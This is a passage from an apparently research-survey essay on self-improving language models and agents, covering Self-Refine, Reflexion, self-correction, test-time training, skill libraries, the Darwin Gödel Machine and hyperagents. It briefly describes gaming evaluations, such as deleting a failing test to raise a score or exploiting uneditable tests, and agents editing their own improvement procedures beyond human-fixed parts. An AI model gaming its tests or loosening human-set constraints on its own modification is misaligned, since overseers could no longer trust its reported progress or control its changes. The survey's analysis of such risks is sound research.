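In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, one model both writes responses and grades them, so the evaluator changes along with the system. This points toward open-ended improvement, and Chen, Wang and Qu call it the first widely noted example of a genuinely recursive training loop. But people still choose the training procedure, decide when to stop and test the result on outside benchmarks. The evaluator isn't guaranteed to get better as it changes, and only part of the improvement process can change.

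The Darwin Gödel Machine is bounded in that its benchmarks stay fixed, but because it edits its own code, it has at least started towards open-ended improvement. Zhang and colleagues stress that it depends on external benchmarks and criteria designed by people, while *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the modified agent takes part in the next improvement cycle. These descriptions are compatible, since the first describes the evaluator and the second the improver.

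AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to search for better programs, found faster matrix-multiplication code that Google uses in its AI infrastructure. Suppose such code shortens the training of the model used for the next search. The output of one cycle then speeds up the next, although no program has rewritten itself and speed is still measured the same way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows for this kind of recursion, which can run through an arrangement of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers, but adds that growing AI participation does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process. Whether the improver got better depends on what counts as the improver. The model that proposed the code has not changed, but the wider process of building models has become more productive. That gain happens only once unless someone finds another speedup.

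### A difference of kind or of degree

The best argument for the distinction is that a changing evaluator makes scores hard to interpret. The first attempt at the median function in the opening section passed two of three tests. Deleting the failed test would have raised its score to 100% without fixing anything. The finished function passed all three tests, but adding a fourth for an empty list could lower its score to 75%, even though the function would be unchanged and the test suite would be better. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) notes that an increase in capability and a change in the definition of success can produce the same number inside a loop. Its advice is to "improve the working signal, never the anchor". A-Evolve-Training did roughly this when it stopped relying on its development score and kept its external target.

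A weakness of the advice is that an anchor can be wrong. A team that refused to add the empty-list test for the sake of stability would preserve a fault. Yampolskiy leaves open whether a recursively improving system must keep some parts unchanged, such as its goals or its verification module. He also reports Hugo de Garis's point that such a system has trouble assessing changes to its top-level structures, because no higher-level module judges them. The Gödel machine avoids this by using the old criterion to judge each new one, but if the original criterion is mistaken, the machine also uses it to judge any correction.

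The main objection to the distinction is that it divides a continuum. Even Chen, Wang and Qu write that harness and skill evolution is where bounded refinement "starts shading into" open-ended self-modification. An evaluator can also be partly fixed, as when developers retrain a reward model every month on fresh human ratings. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats recursion as a quantity. Its model of a whole AI research and development system measures how strongly better AI raises later research productivity, how long that takes, and how much harder progress becomes as capability advances. On this view, a system may be slightly or strongly recursive, and there is no single point at which recursion begins.

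The objection is convincing about the improver, because an improver that is 1% more effective than its predecessor meets Ye and colleagues' requirement but falls far short of the intelligence explosion Good imagined. It is less convincing about the evaluator, since whether a loop has permission to edit its tests is usually a yes-or-no fact that an engineer can look up. A system can learn to exploit tests it cannot edit, but checking its permissions still gives outsiders a definite answer to one question. They would need to check the other two questions as well, since a company could truthfully call a system bounded because its benchmark is fixed, even if the system runs without human review and its improver gets stronger every round.

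## Refining answers and weights during use

The most widely used improvement loops revise the answer to a single request without changing the system. Most follow a pattern of generating, critiquing and revising that two papers established in 2023. Researchers have since questioned how much the critique contributes, because a model might do just as well by trying again. A newer family of methods adjusts the model's weights for each request.

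### Self-Refine and Reflexion

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave one model three jobs, each with its own prompt:

1. Generate: the model receives the task and writes a first draft.
2. Critique: the model receives the task and the latest draft, and writes feedback. Examples in the prompt show it how to name the phrase or line at fault and propose a specific change.
3. Revise: the model receives the task with all earlier drafts and critiques, and writes a new draft. Then the loop returns to the second step.

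The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds (at most four in the experiments), or earlier if the critique contains a signal that the draft is good enough. The last draft normally becomes the answer, with no check to reject a revision that made it worse. In tasks with several criteria, such as inventing acronyms, a revision can improve one quality while worsening another. For these tasks, the model also gives each draft numerical scores, which help the system select an output.

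Across seven tasks, the average gain was about 20 percentage points. Gains were especially large on tasks scored by the preferences of people or GPT-4. In dialogue, for example, GPT-4's score rose from 25.4 to 74.6, but on school mathematics problems it rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Poor feedback partly explains the small gain in mathematics. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good, although it solved only about 75% of them, so it must have approved at least three-quarters of its wrong answers. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain exceeded five points.

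*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduces a loop for agents that can retry a whole task. An actor attempts the task and an evaluator scores the attempt. A third component, usually another prompt to a language model, takes the attempt and its score and writes a short lesson. The actor then starts over with the lesson in its prompt. The memory holds between one and three lessons. The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the agent runs out of tries.

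In one simulated household, an agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up the mug first and failed. It then noted that it should find the lamp on desk 1 before looking for the mug, and its second attempt succeeded. Agents that remembered such lessons completed 130 of 134 household tasks over twelve trials. Under a simple rule, an agent gave up and reflected when it had repeated an action with the same result for more than three cycles or had taken more than 30 actions.

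For programming tasks, the model writes up to six tests of its own and stops when its program passes them. This raised GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, from 80.1% to 91.0%. On MBPP, a similar set, the score fell from 80.1% to 77.1%. The results differed because 16.3% of the programs that passed the model's tests on MBPP were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

Shinn and colleagues also tested the parts of the loop separately on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60%. Adding tests without written reflection left the score at 60%, adding reflection without tests lowered it to 52%, and adding both raised it to 68%. Each eight-point change is only four problems, so the exact sizes are uncertain. A plausible cause of the drop to 52% is that, without tests to show when a program was finished, the model kept editing programs that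 already worked.

### Correcting reasoning without outside feedback

In Reflexion's question-answering experiments, the evaluator compared each attempt with the correct answer. A user with a real question doesn't have that answer, so *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested "intrinsic self-correction", in which the model answers a question, then reviews its answer without outside feedback and answers again, for up to two rounds.

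They ran the procedure in two ways: one used the correct answer to decide when to stop, and the other let the model decide whether to keep its answer. The table gives the percentage correct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

| Model and test | First answer | Corrected, with the right answer as stopping rule | After two rounds without it |
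|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

When the loop uses the right answer to decide when to stop, it only retries wrong answers, so the score can rise but never fall. On a multiple-choice test, learning that an answer is wrong also eliminates an option. Without access to the right answers, all four scores fell. GPT-4 answered a sample of 200 questions, so its drop on GSM8K means 13 fewer correct answers. The size of the drop depended on how the review prompt was worded. With one version, GPT-4-Turbo fell by only half a point on GSM8K, but no version produced a gain.

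Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning. Some simple arithmetic shows how good that judgement has to be. Let p be the share of first answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers that a revision fixes, and b the share of right answers that it breaks. The accuracy after revision is

p′ = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)f,

which is higher than p only if f/b > p/(1 − p). At 50% accuracy, the model only has to fix wrong answers at a higher rate than it breaks right ones. At GPT-4's 95.5%, the rate of fixing has to be 21 times as high. Unaided correction can therefore hurt a strong model even if the model judges answers fairly well.

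Huang and colleagues also found two ways in which earlier experiments had overstated the benefits of self-correction. One was to compare methods that call a model many times with a single call. When three copies of GPT-3.5 debated their answers over two rounds, using nine responses in all, they scored 83.0% on GSM8K, against 76.7% for one answer. But a majority vote among nine independent answers, a method called self-consistency, scored 88.2%.

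The other was to start from a poor prompt. One Self-Refine task was to write text containing 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt did not clearly require all the words, but the critique prompt had the model identify any that were missing. In the original experiment, correction raised ChatGPT's coverage of the words from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues added the missing instruction to the first prompt, the first draft alone reached 81.8%, and correction then lowered coverage to 75.1%.

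### When a second look helps

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, separated three questions that earlier papers had often mixed together. They asked whether a model can improve its best first answer unaided, whether it can do so with outside information, and whether the final answer is better than other methods would produce with a similar amount of computation. An experiment that settles one of these may leave the others open. For instance, a system that searches the web only while correcting its answer may produce a good final result, but it could have searched before writing the first draft. Running code is fairer help, because there is nothing to run until the model has written a program.

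Their survey covers work up to May 2024. It found no convincing case of models correcting their answers unaided in general tasks. The exceptions were tasks in which checking is much easier than answering. If a model has to name politicians born in New York, for example, it can check the names one at a time. The survey also found broad agreement that correction works with reliable outside feedback. Fine-tuning a model to give or use feedback worked too, though it often took more than 100,000 training examples.

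In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on tasks of this kind. In SAT problems, the model must set each variable to true or false so that a logical formula is true. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values. All five models improved on these problems, with Mistral Large going from 35% to 65% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 76% to 94%. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the gains ranged from about one to seven points.

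The rates at which a model corrects wrong answers and spoils right ones are more informative than its overall score. On SAT, Mistral Large corrected half of its wrong answers and spoiled only 6% of its right ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 16% of its wrong answers and spoiled 27% of its right ones. Its score still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 35.4%, because it had started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. Simply answering the questions again could produce the same pattern, and Stav and colleagues did not test simple retries for comparison. The SAT result is better evidence of real checking, since a model that simply answered again would probably have lost more of its right answers.

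Models can also revise their answers routinely, whether or not revision helps. In the word game Codenames, where a player gives a clue to help a partner guess certain words, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

It is less clear how far reasoning models have changed the 2023 picture. Developers use reinforcement learning to train these models to work through a problem at length before answering. In a later addition to their survey, Kamoi and colleagues point to OpenAI's o1, which learned in training to recognise mistakes and try other strategies as it reasons. These models may therefore correct many of their mistakes before the user sees an answer, which would leave less for a separate review to fix. The small gains of the Gemini Pro models fit this explanation. Stav and colleagues also suggest that strong models have little room to improve. This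 is true on SAT, where Gemini 3 Pro started at 97%, but not on Humanity's Last Exam.

More self-reflection does not always lead to more correction. Chen, Wang and Qu cite work in which wrong chains of reasoning contained more unproductive self-reflection than right ones of the same length. They also describe ThinkTwice, which trains a model to solve problems and refine its solutions, using the same right-or-wrong reward for both. None of these studies compared one model before and after such training with the same number of attempts, which would be necessary to isolate the training's effect. The 2023 conclusion no longer holds for all models and tasks, but unaided correction still seems unreliable where the model cannot check its answer.

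### What changes after many rounds

In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) had three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash) revise their answers ten times. The 144 sequences covered arithmetic, code, explanations and reflective writing. DeVilling used normalised edit distance to measure how much the text changed between rounds. Without outside input, the change fell by 55%, from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven.

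Edit distance should fall once a model has found the right answer, but accuracy in arithmetic and code stayed level or fell slightly, so the models were often settling on wrong answers. In half of the sequences, the model received one outside check in the third round, such as a calculation or a verified fact. The edit distance then rose by 28%, from 0.148 to 0.190. This measures only how much the models rewrote, which can increase without any gain in accuracy.

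The experiment shows that ten rounds of unguided revision gave these models little benefit. DeVilling goes too far in interpreting the results as a structural limit, whereby a model that receives no new evidence can only rephrase what it has. The instructions were to improve the answers without adding new information, which would reduce change in any system. The SAT results also show that a model can improve by working out something it had not yet worked out, such as whether its solution satisfies the formula.

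Revision can still improve the wording. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) studied literary translation with several models and language pairs. Human evaluators found gains mainly in fluency, style and terminology, and much smaller gains in accuracy of meaning. The most reliable procedure was to translate the whole document first and then refine it segment by segment with a simple prompt. Chen, Wang and Qu also note the study's finding that refinement moves a text towards what the refining model would have written anyway instead of repairing the draft's particular errors.

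Better style is an improvement in a translated novel, but a reader who doesn't know the original language may mistake a smoother translation for a more accurate one. The pattern also matches the Self-Refine results, where preference-based scores rose sharply while mathematics scores barely changed.

### Feedback or another try

If a model solves a problem on its fifth attempt, the feedback on the first four may have helped, or the model may have succeeded by chance. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, designed an experiment to separate these effects. A student model attempts a problem, and an automatic program checks the answer. If the answer is wrong, a teacher model may write feedback, and the student tries again, up to ten attempts in total. The experiment used thirteen models with publicly available weights as both students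 and teachers.

The table compares three conditions. In the first, the student is given its earlier attempts but no feedback. In the second, it writes its own feedback. In the third, it gets feedback from whichever teacher worked best for it. The figures are average percentages solved within ten attempts, with the gain over the first attempt in brackets.

| Test | Retry only | Own feedback | Best teacher |
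|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | 43.9 (+20.7) | 48.6 (+24.7) | 60.5 (+36.9) |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | 52.8 (+17.8) | 57.0 (+23.8) | 68.7 (+35.1) |
| BBEH Linguini (language puzzles) | 12.0 (+7.6) | 12.6 (+9.1) | 21.6 (+17.6) |
| ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) | 18.2 (+11.6) | 26.9 (+17.1) | 33.2 (+23.1) |

Retrying alone produced roughly half of the gain seen with the best teacher. A student's own feedback added between four and nine points on three of the tests and almost nothing on the language puzzles. (The paper is inconsistent about the puzzles: the table shows a small advantage for self-feedback, while the text describes a small disadvantage.)

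Every condition stopped at the first right answer, so a student could never spoil a correct solution. Huang and colleagues objected to this same advantage. It raises the figures in all three columns above what a student could expect on its own, but does not favour one column over another. The last column is also limited because a strong teacher may know how to solve a problem that the student cannot, so the improvement from its advice is not the student's own.

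Kamoi and colleagues identified producing feedback as the main bottleneck, whereas Cupiał and colleagues stress the ability to use it. In their experiment, the choice of student explained more of the variation in gains than the choice of teacher. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, started ahead of the smaller Gemma 4 31B on three of the four tests, but Gemma usually gained much more and finished ahead. The two views are compatible, because a given student benefits from better advice than it can write for itself, and some students use the same advice much better than others.

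Chen, Wang and Qu describe a placebo-controlled study of small code models that isolates the effect of feedback in another way. The idea comes from drug trials, where some patients receive a treatment that looks real but lacks the active ingredient. For the median function in the opening section, the real feedback was that the program returned 3 instead of 2.5. A placebo could be a message of the same length that merely repeats the task. If both messages helped equally, the benefit would come from seeing the problem again. According to the study, a failing test helps because it is a counterexample, which proves the current program wrong. Chen, Wang and Qu do not give the size of the effect.

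Even a real counterexample may not show where a program's fault is. A system called FLARE uses a small diagnostic model to estimate which lines are most likely to contain the fault before the main model revises the program.

### The cost of trying again

Each round of Self-Refine needs two more calls to the model, one for the critique and one for the revision, so two rounds take five calls instead of one. Later calls also take more compute, because the revision prompt contains every earlier draft and critique. Meanwhile, the gains shrink. When the task was to include a list of given words, average scores went from 29.0 to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7 over three rounds. In the experiments by Cupiał and colleagues, the second attempt alone accounted for 31% to 58% of the gain from ten attempts.

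Chen, Wang and Qu also report a study that compared 34 configurations of majority voting, self-refinement, debate and mixtures of agents. The largest gain over a single step-by-step answer was 7.1 percentage points, using about 20 times the computation. Over 100 questions, that is about seven more correct answers, each requiring as much extra computation as about 270 single answers. That may be justified for finding a fault in a bank's software, but not for answering a casual question about a film.

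The 7.1-point gain was the largest across all four approaches, so self-refinement gained at most that much in the study. The gains from voting levelled off early, while those from using several agents continued. Gains can be larger on other tests. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, a vote among nine answers gained 11.5 points. Snell and colleagues, cited by Chen, Wang and Qu, found that devoting computation to revision and search during use can work better than devoting it to a larger model.

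### Updating weights for a request

Test-time training uses the extra computation to change the model's weights. The system turns the request into a small training task, trains the model on it, and then answers with the adjusted model. In its simplest form, one step of this training is

θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ; q),

where θ stands for the weights, q for the request, and L for a measure of error that the system can calculate without knowing the answer. The term ∇L gives the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The system may take many such steps before answering.

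The difficult part is finding a useful L, but some requests include correct answers to train on. Suppose a puzzle shows three grids with their transformed versions, and the task is to transform a fourth. The system can hide each transformed grid in turn, train the model to predict it from the other two pairs, and then attempt the fourth grid.

Many requests contain no examples. In that case, the system could sample twenty answers and train the model towards the most common one. This makes the model more reliable on the question if that answer is right, but strengthens the mistake if it is wrong. A system that changes its weights therefore still needs a good evaluator.

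The system may update all the weights or only a small set added for this purpose. If it restores θ after answering, the change is as temporary as a revised draft, but if it keeps θ′, the change carries over to the next request. Chen, Wang and Qu describe methods across this range. One fine-tunes the model on an objective built for a single query. Others turn reasoning that the model would normally discard into small, lasting memories, or add a periodic "sleep" phase that moves experience from the prompt into the long-term weights.

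Their additional search found 87 papers on such methods, many of which use the older name "test-time adaptation". According to Chen, Wang and Qu, training on a single query can correct misconceptions that a model with fixed weights cannot correct however many times it revises its answer, but they report no measured gain to support this. The idea is plausible, since a model whose weights favour a mistake may repeat it in every draft. A fair test would compare this training with a fixed-weight model given the same amount of computation, much as Cupiał and colleagues compared feedback with plain retries.

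Keeping the update also makes errors more harmful, because a bad change to the weights can affect every later request. A developer who notices the problem can restore an earlier copy of the model, but this also discards any useful updates made after that copy was saved.

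## Agents that rewrite their own skills, prompts and code

An agent can keep what it learns without changing its model's weights by editing the harness around the model, which includes its prompts, tools, skills and control code. These are files, so an edit stays until someone reverses it, and later edits can build on it. For example, an agent that writes a better tool for searching code can use it to find the next part of its own code to improve. Bad edits stay too, so the agent's progress depends heavily on how the system decides which edits to keep.

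### Skill libraries

Voyager (Wang and colleagues, 2023) was an early agent of this kind. It played the computer game Minecraft by writing a small program for each new task, running it, and revising it in response to errors. When a program worked, Voyager stored it with a description. For later tasks, it looked up programs with similar descriptions and built longer programs from them. Its library grew, but its procedure for writing and storing programs stayed the same. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) therefore places it among systems that do not rewrite the procedure by which they improve.

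In today's agents, a skill is usually a folder of written instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts, templates or worked examples. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million skills in code repositories, marketplaces and partner collections, with some duplicates across sources. They had agents attempt the same tasks with and without skills, and scored the results with automatic tests. The skills had to teach a method for a class of problems and could not contain the answer to a particular one.

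*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports the benchmark's early results. Skills written by people raised the average pass rate by 16.2 percentage points, from 24.3% to about 40.6%. When agents wrote their own, the average was 1.3 points lower than with no skills. In a later version, with 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and harness, human-written skills raised the average by 16.6 points. Li and colleagues tested self-written skills on three of those combinations, and pass rates fell by 8.1 to 11.5 points.

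The agents had to write these skills before attempting the task, so they could record only what their models already knew. Voyager, by contrast, stored programs that had worked. In the SkillsBench runs, some agents never opened the skills they had written, some put effort into writing them instead of into the task, and some followed wrong instructions that were stated confidently. The human-written skills helped most in natural science (28.8 points) and much less in software engineering (11.6), which fits the idea that skills help when they supply something the model lacks. Compact skills added 19.0 points, while comprehensive ones added 0.7.

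Some of the human advantage may come from the tests. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026), an audit of the benchmark's code, found that several of the largest gains came on tasks whose tests require conventions that the instructions don't mention. A skill that mentions the convention helps the agent pass but may not make the agent better at the underlying work.

### Revising skills after seeing them used

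Models do better at improving skills when they can see what went wrong. *SkillAxe* (Gautam, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2026) ran an agent on each task with and without a model-written skill. Other model calls then judged whether the skill helped, applied to the right tasks and covered the reasonable ways of doing the job, and whether the agent followed it. A model used these findings to rewrite the skill, without access to the right answers.

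An important part of the method is deciding whether the skill or the agent was at fault. For example, a skill might require a yellow background for assumptions in a spreadsheet, and the agent might pick the wrong yellow. If the skill included the exact colour code, the agent made the mistake and the rule should stay. If the skill only included the word "yellow", the colour code should be added to the rule.

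One round of revision raised the pass rate on SkillsBench from 32.5% to 41.6%. The share of tasks on which the agent produced anything to evaluate rose from 49.4% to 72.7%, while correctness among those outputs stayed about the same, so the better skills mainly helped agents finish. In a separate experiment on spreadsheets, the system built 22 skills from 200 training tasks, and the pass rate on 50 other tasks rose from 16% to 52%.

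Rewriting skills without first diagnosing their weaknesses can also help. In *SkillEval* (2026), the pass rate on a selection of SkillsBench tasks rose from 18.6% to 38.3% after a model revised the skills, and to 48.1% when the model also received scores for each skill's weaknesses. About two-thirds of the total gain came without the scores. Good skills have less to fix, and *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026) found no clear difference between human-curated skills and rewritten versions of them.

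Small gains on this benchmark need careful interpretation because scores vary between runs. *VISE* (2026) reports scores of 52.4 and 46.4 from two evaluations of the same method, but in both the method scored about 10 points higher than an agent with no skills tested alongside it. Comparing scores from different papers could easily introduce an error larger than the effect of a revision.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

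Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, went further than a skill library and let a coding agent edit its own program. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires a proof before it makes a change, whereas their system makes the change and tests the new version on programming tasks. The first agent has a model with fixed weights and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files.

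1. Archive: it tests the first agent and stores it with its score.
2. Choice of parent: it draws an agent from the archive at random, favouring agents that score well and have few working children.
3. Diagnosis: a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, phrased as a request to a programmer.
4. Self-edit: the parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
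5. Test: the child attempts 10 tasks. If it does well enough, it attempts 50 more, and on one benchmark the best children attempt a further 140.
6. Admission: the child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent. Then the system returns to the second step.

The probability of choosing an agent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

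where a is the share of tasks it solves and n is its number of working children. An agent that solves half of its tasks and has four children has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that solves 40% and has no children has a weight of 0.27, so the system is nearly three times as likely to pick it. This prevents the search from spending all its effort on the current leader. It paid off in the main run, where the ancestry of the best agent included two drops in score.

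After 80 rounds, performance on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark figure is the better estimate of general improvement because most of those tasks did not influence the search. The agents made changes that a human programmer might make. They learned to view a file by line, replace a single passage, attempt a solution several times, and have a model choose the best attempt.

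Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which mattered.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, latest working agent only | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Best agent always chosen as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

When the first agent made every edit, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 when each agent edited itself. So most of the gain did not depend on the editor getting better. Without the archive of earlier agents there was almost no progress, because one bad edit damaged the only agent left to make the next one.

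The comparison is not quite equal, because the full system had more money spent on it. Its run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, whereas each run without self-editing or without the archive cost about $10,000. All the runs had the same number of rounds, but 51.3% of the full system's agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in each of the other versions, and those agents go on to longer and more expensive tests. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full system three times on Polyglot, with a mean of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so at least the Polyglot result was not a lucky run.

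Much of the system stayed fixed: the models' weights, the benchmarks, the rules for choosing parents and admitting children, and the instructions for the diagnosis. The diagnosing model saw the benchmark tests that were hidden from the coding agent, so it could have proposed edits tailored to them. Zhang and colleagues looked for such edits by hand and found none.

### The objection that people hard-code the improver

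In *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) object to fixed procedures for self-improvement, such as fixed diagnosis instructions. Metacognition here means assessing and directing one's own learning. In most self-improving agents it is extrinsic, because people have decided in advance how the agent finds its weaknesses and what it does about them. Liu and van der Schaar argue that such agents will improve more by making more of these decisions themselves. They still want people to share in the decisions, and they call for oversight that develops along with the agents' abilities.

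The objection applies to the Darwin Gödel Machine but not to STOP or Gödel Agent, two systems from 2024 that could already revise their own improvement procedures. Gödel Agent did so by changing its program while it was running. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the fact that editing an agent is a programming task, so an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at editing agents. Getting better at writing poems would give an agent no such advantage.

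*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this dependence but kept the archive. A hyperagent is one program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits both the task agent and itself. The meta agent receives the code, the earlier results and the number of rounds left, and chooses what to change.

On Polyglot the new system gained about as much as the old one, from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. The more interesting tests were outside programming. One was to predict whether a conference accepted a paper, and the other was to write a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated robot's behaviour during training. The search used rewards for walking, while the final test required one that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The figures are medians of five runs on tasks the search never used.

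| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The same, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.00 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.00 | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The original system's failure supports Liu and van der Schaar, since its hard-coded instructions were of little use on tasks other than coding. But hyperagents did not outperform the hand-adapted version by a statistically significant margin, so the experiment is better evidence that an agent can replace people in adapting the procedure than that it can do this work better than they can. The scores of zero also exaggerate the gains. The starting agent should have got some yes-or-no predictions right by chance, but it scored zero because it did not give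 its answers in the required format.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also moved evolved meta agents to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each meta agent and gave it 50 rounds to improve a task agent. The original meta agent made no progress, with a median score of 0.0, while the evolved ones reached 0.630. Moving only the meta agent gave 0.620, and moving only the task agent gave 0.100, so nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent.

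The evolved meta agents had added tools for tracking scores and a memory of what earlier edits had done. One entry in that memory was a note that a recent change had overcorrected, so that the agent now accepted 94% of papers, with a plan to fix it. These additions are useful for almost any task, which probably explains why they transferred.

The head start made little difference to the final result. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let the meta agents keep changing for 200 rounds, those with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those starting from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that could easily be chance. Hyperagents that started from an existing human-designed grader raised accuracy on the full set of problems from 56.1% to 60.1%. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues state that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

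*Skill∞* (2026) applies the same idea to skills. It revises both an agent's skills and the meta-skill, the written procedure for revising them. Agents passed 55.9% of SkillsBench tasks with the original meta-skill and 60.7% with the revised one, more than with human-curated skills. The main change was a stricter test of whether a problem is fixed. The agent must make progress on it in a new attempt, and mentioning the problem in a skill isn't enough.

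The narrow form of the objection doesn't apply to these systems, because their editing procedure can change. In the main hyperagent experiments, people still chose the tasks, the scoring and the rule for picking parents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues kept these parts fixed partly for stability and safety, but have begun to experiment with letting agents change how parents are chosen.

### How far the gains transfer

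An edited harness may contain generally useful methods, or it may contain tricks specific to the tasks used to select it. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced mixed evidence. The harness it evolved on SWE-bench with one Claude model raised the SWE-bench score of a newer one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19.0% to 59.5%. That harness also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, close to the 30.7% of the harness evolved there. The Polyglot harness scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points above the starting agent. On Polyglot, it raised the scores of two Claude models by just over one point each, or about three tasks out of 225.

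Harness changes may also do little for tasks that depend mainly on the model's own reasoning. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the harness of SICA, another self-editing coding agent, gave no gain over the bare model on competition mathematics and difficult science questions.

Giving the editor better evidence can make its edits more general. The Darwin Gödel Machine bases each edit on a single failure, which may have an accidental cause. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds comparisons, either between one agent's attempts at two tasks or between attempts at one task by two agents from different branches of the archive. The comparisons use records from earlier tests, so they need no extra test runs.

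If an agent fails a task that needs parts 1 to 5 of its harness to work, any of the five could be at fault. If it also fails a task that needs parts 4 to 8, and both failures have the same cause, the fault must be in part 4 or 5. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this within a simplified model. The proof assumes that the comparison is sound, but in practice two failures may be unrelated.

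With a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, the evolved harness raised the score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3%. The same harness scored 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though its contribution depends on what DeepSeek would have scored with the original harness. Liu and colleagues also report that their method generalises better than earlier ones to benchmarks not used in the search.

Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, instead restrict the search itself. They describe three ways a harness can overfit, which means scoring higher on the tasks used for selection without getting better at others. The edits may encode details of the benchmark, the system may promote lucky candidates, or the harness may grow more complicated without working better. Luck alone can have a large effect. If twenty edits do nothing and scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of two points, the best of the twenty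 will look nearly four points better on average.

Their system limits the number of separate changes in each proposal and lowers the limit as the run goes on, which makes it easier to tell which change helped. A critic rejects edits that contain names or values from the benchmark before anyone scores them. A candidate must also score at least

S* − δ,

where S* is the best score so far and δ is the variation that the unchanged harness shows over repeated runs. A string of small losses therefore can't pass as noise. If a candidate's gain exceeds δ, its extra cost in tokens must satisfy

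ΔC ≤ β₀ + β₁ΔS,

where ΔC is the proportional rise in cost, ΔS is the gain in score, and β₀ and β₁ set how much the developers will pay for it. Finally, the system marks components for deletion if they keep failing to produce gains. Zhou and colleagues describe a related method for skills, SkillEvoReg, which hides random parts of a skill while the agent works, so that revisions do not come to depend on one particular combination of instructions.

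Xia and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 throughout and evolved separate harnesses for coding, office work and engineering design. On the tasks used for evolution, scores rose by 6.0 points in coding, 4.9 in engineering and 1.1 in office work. On benchmarks not used in the search, scores rose by 1.8 points in coding, 4.3 in engineering and between 3.5 and 4.7 in office work. In office work, four earlier methods kept little of their gains outside the tasks they evolved on, and several ended up scoring lower than the harness they started from.

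RRSI's gains are modest compared with those of the Darwin Gödel Machine, but RRSI had a much stronger starting point. Zhang and Hu's team deliberately started the Darwin Gödel Machine with a bare agent that could not even edit part of a file.

### Errors and safety drift in persistent agents

An error saved in an agent's memory carries over to later tasks and can spread to other files. Suppose an agent processes an American invoice and notes that invoices put the month first. It will then read 3/4/2026 on a British invoice as 4 March, and the result will look normal. If the agent goes on to write a skill for sorting invoices by date, the mistake may end up in that skill too, and deleting the original note would no longer be enough to fix it.

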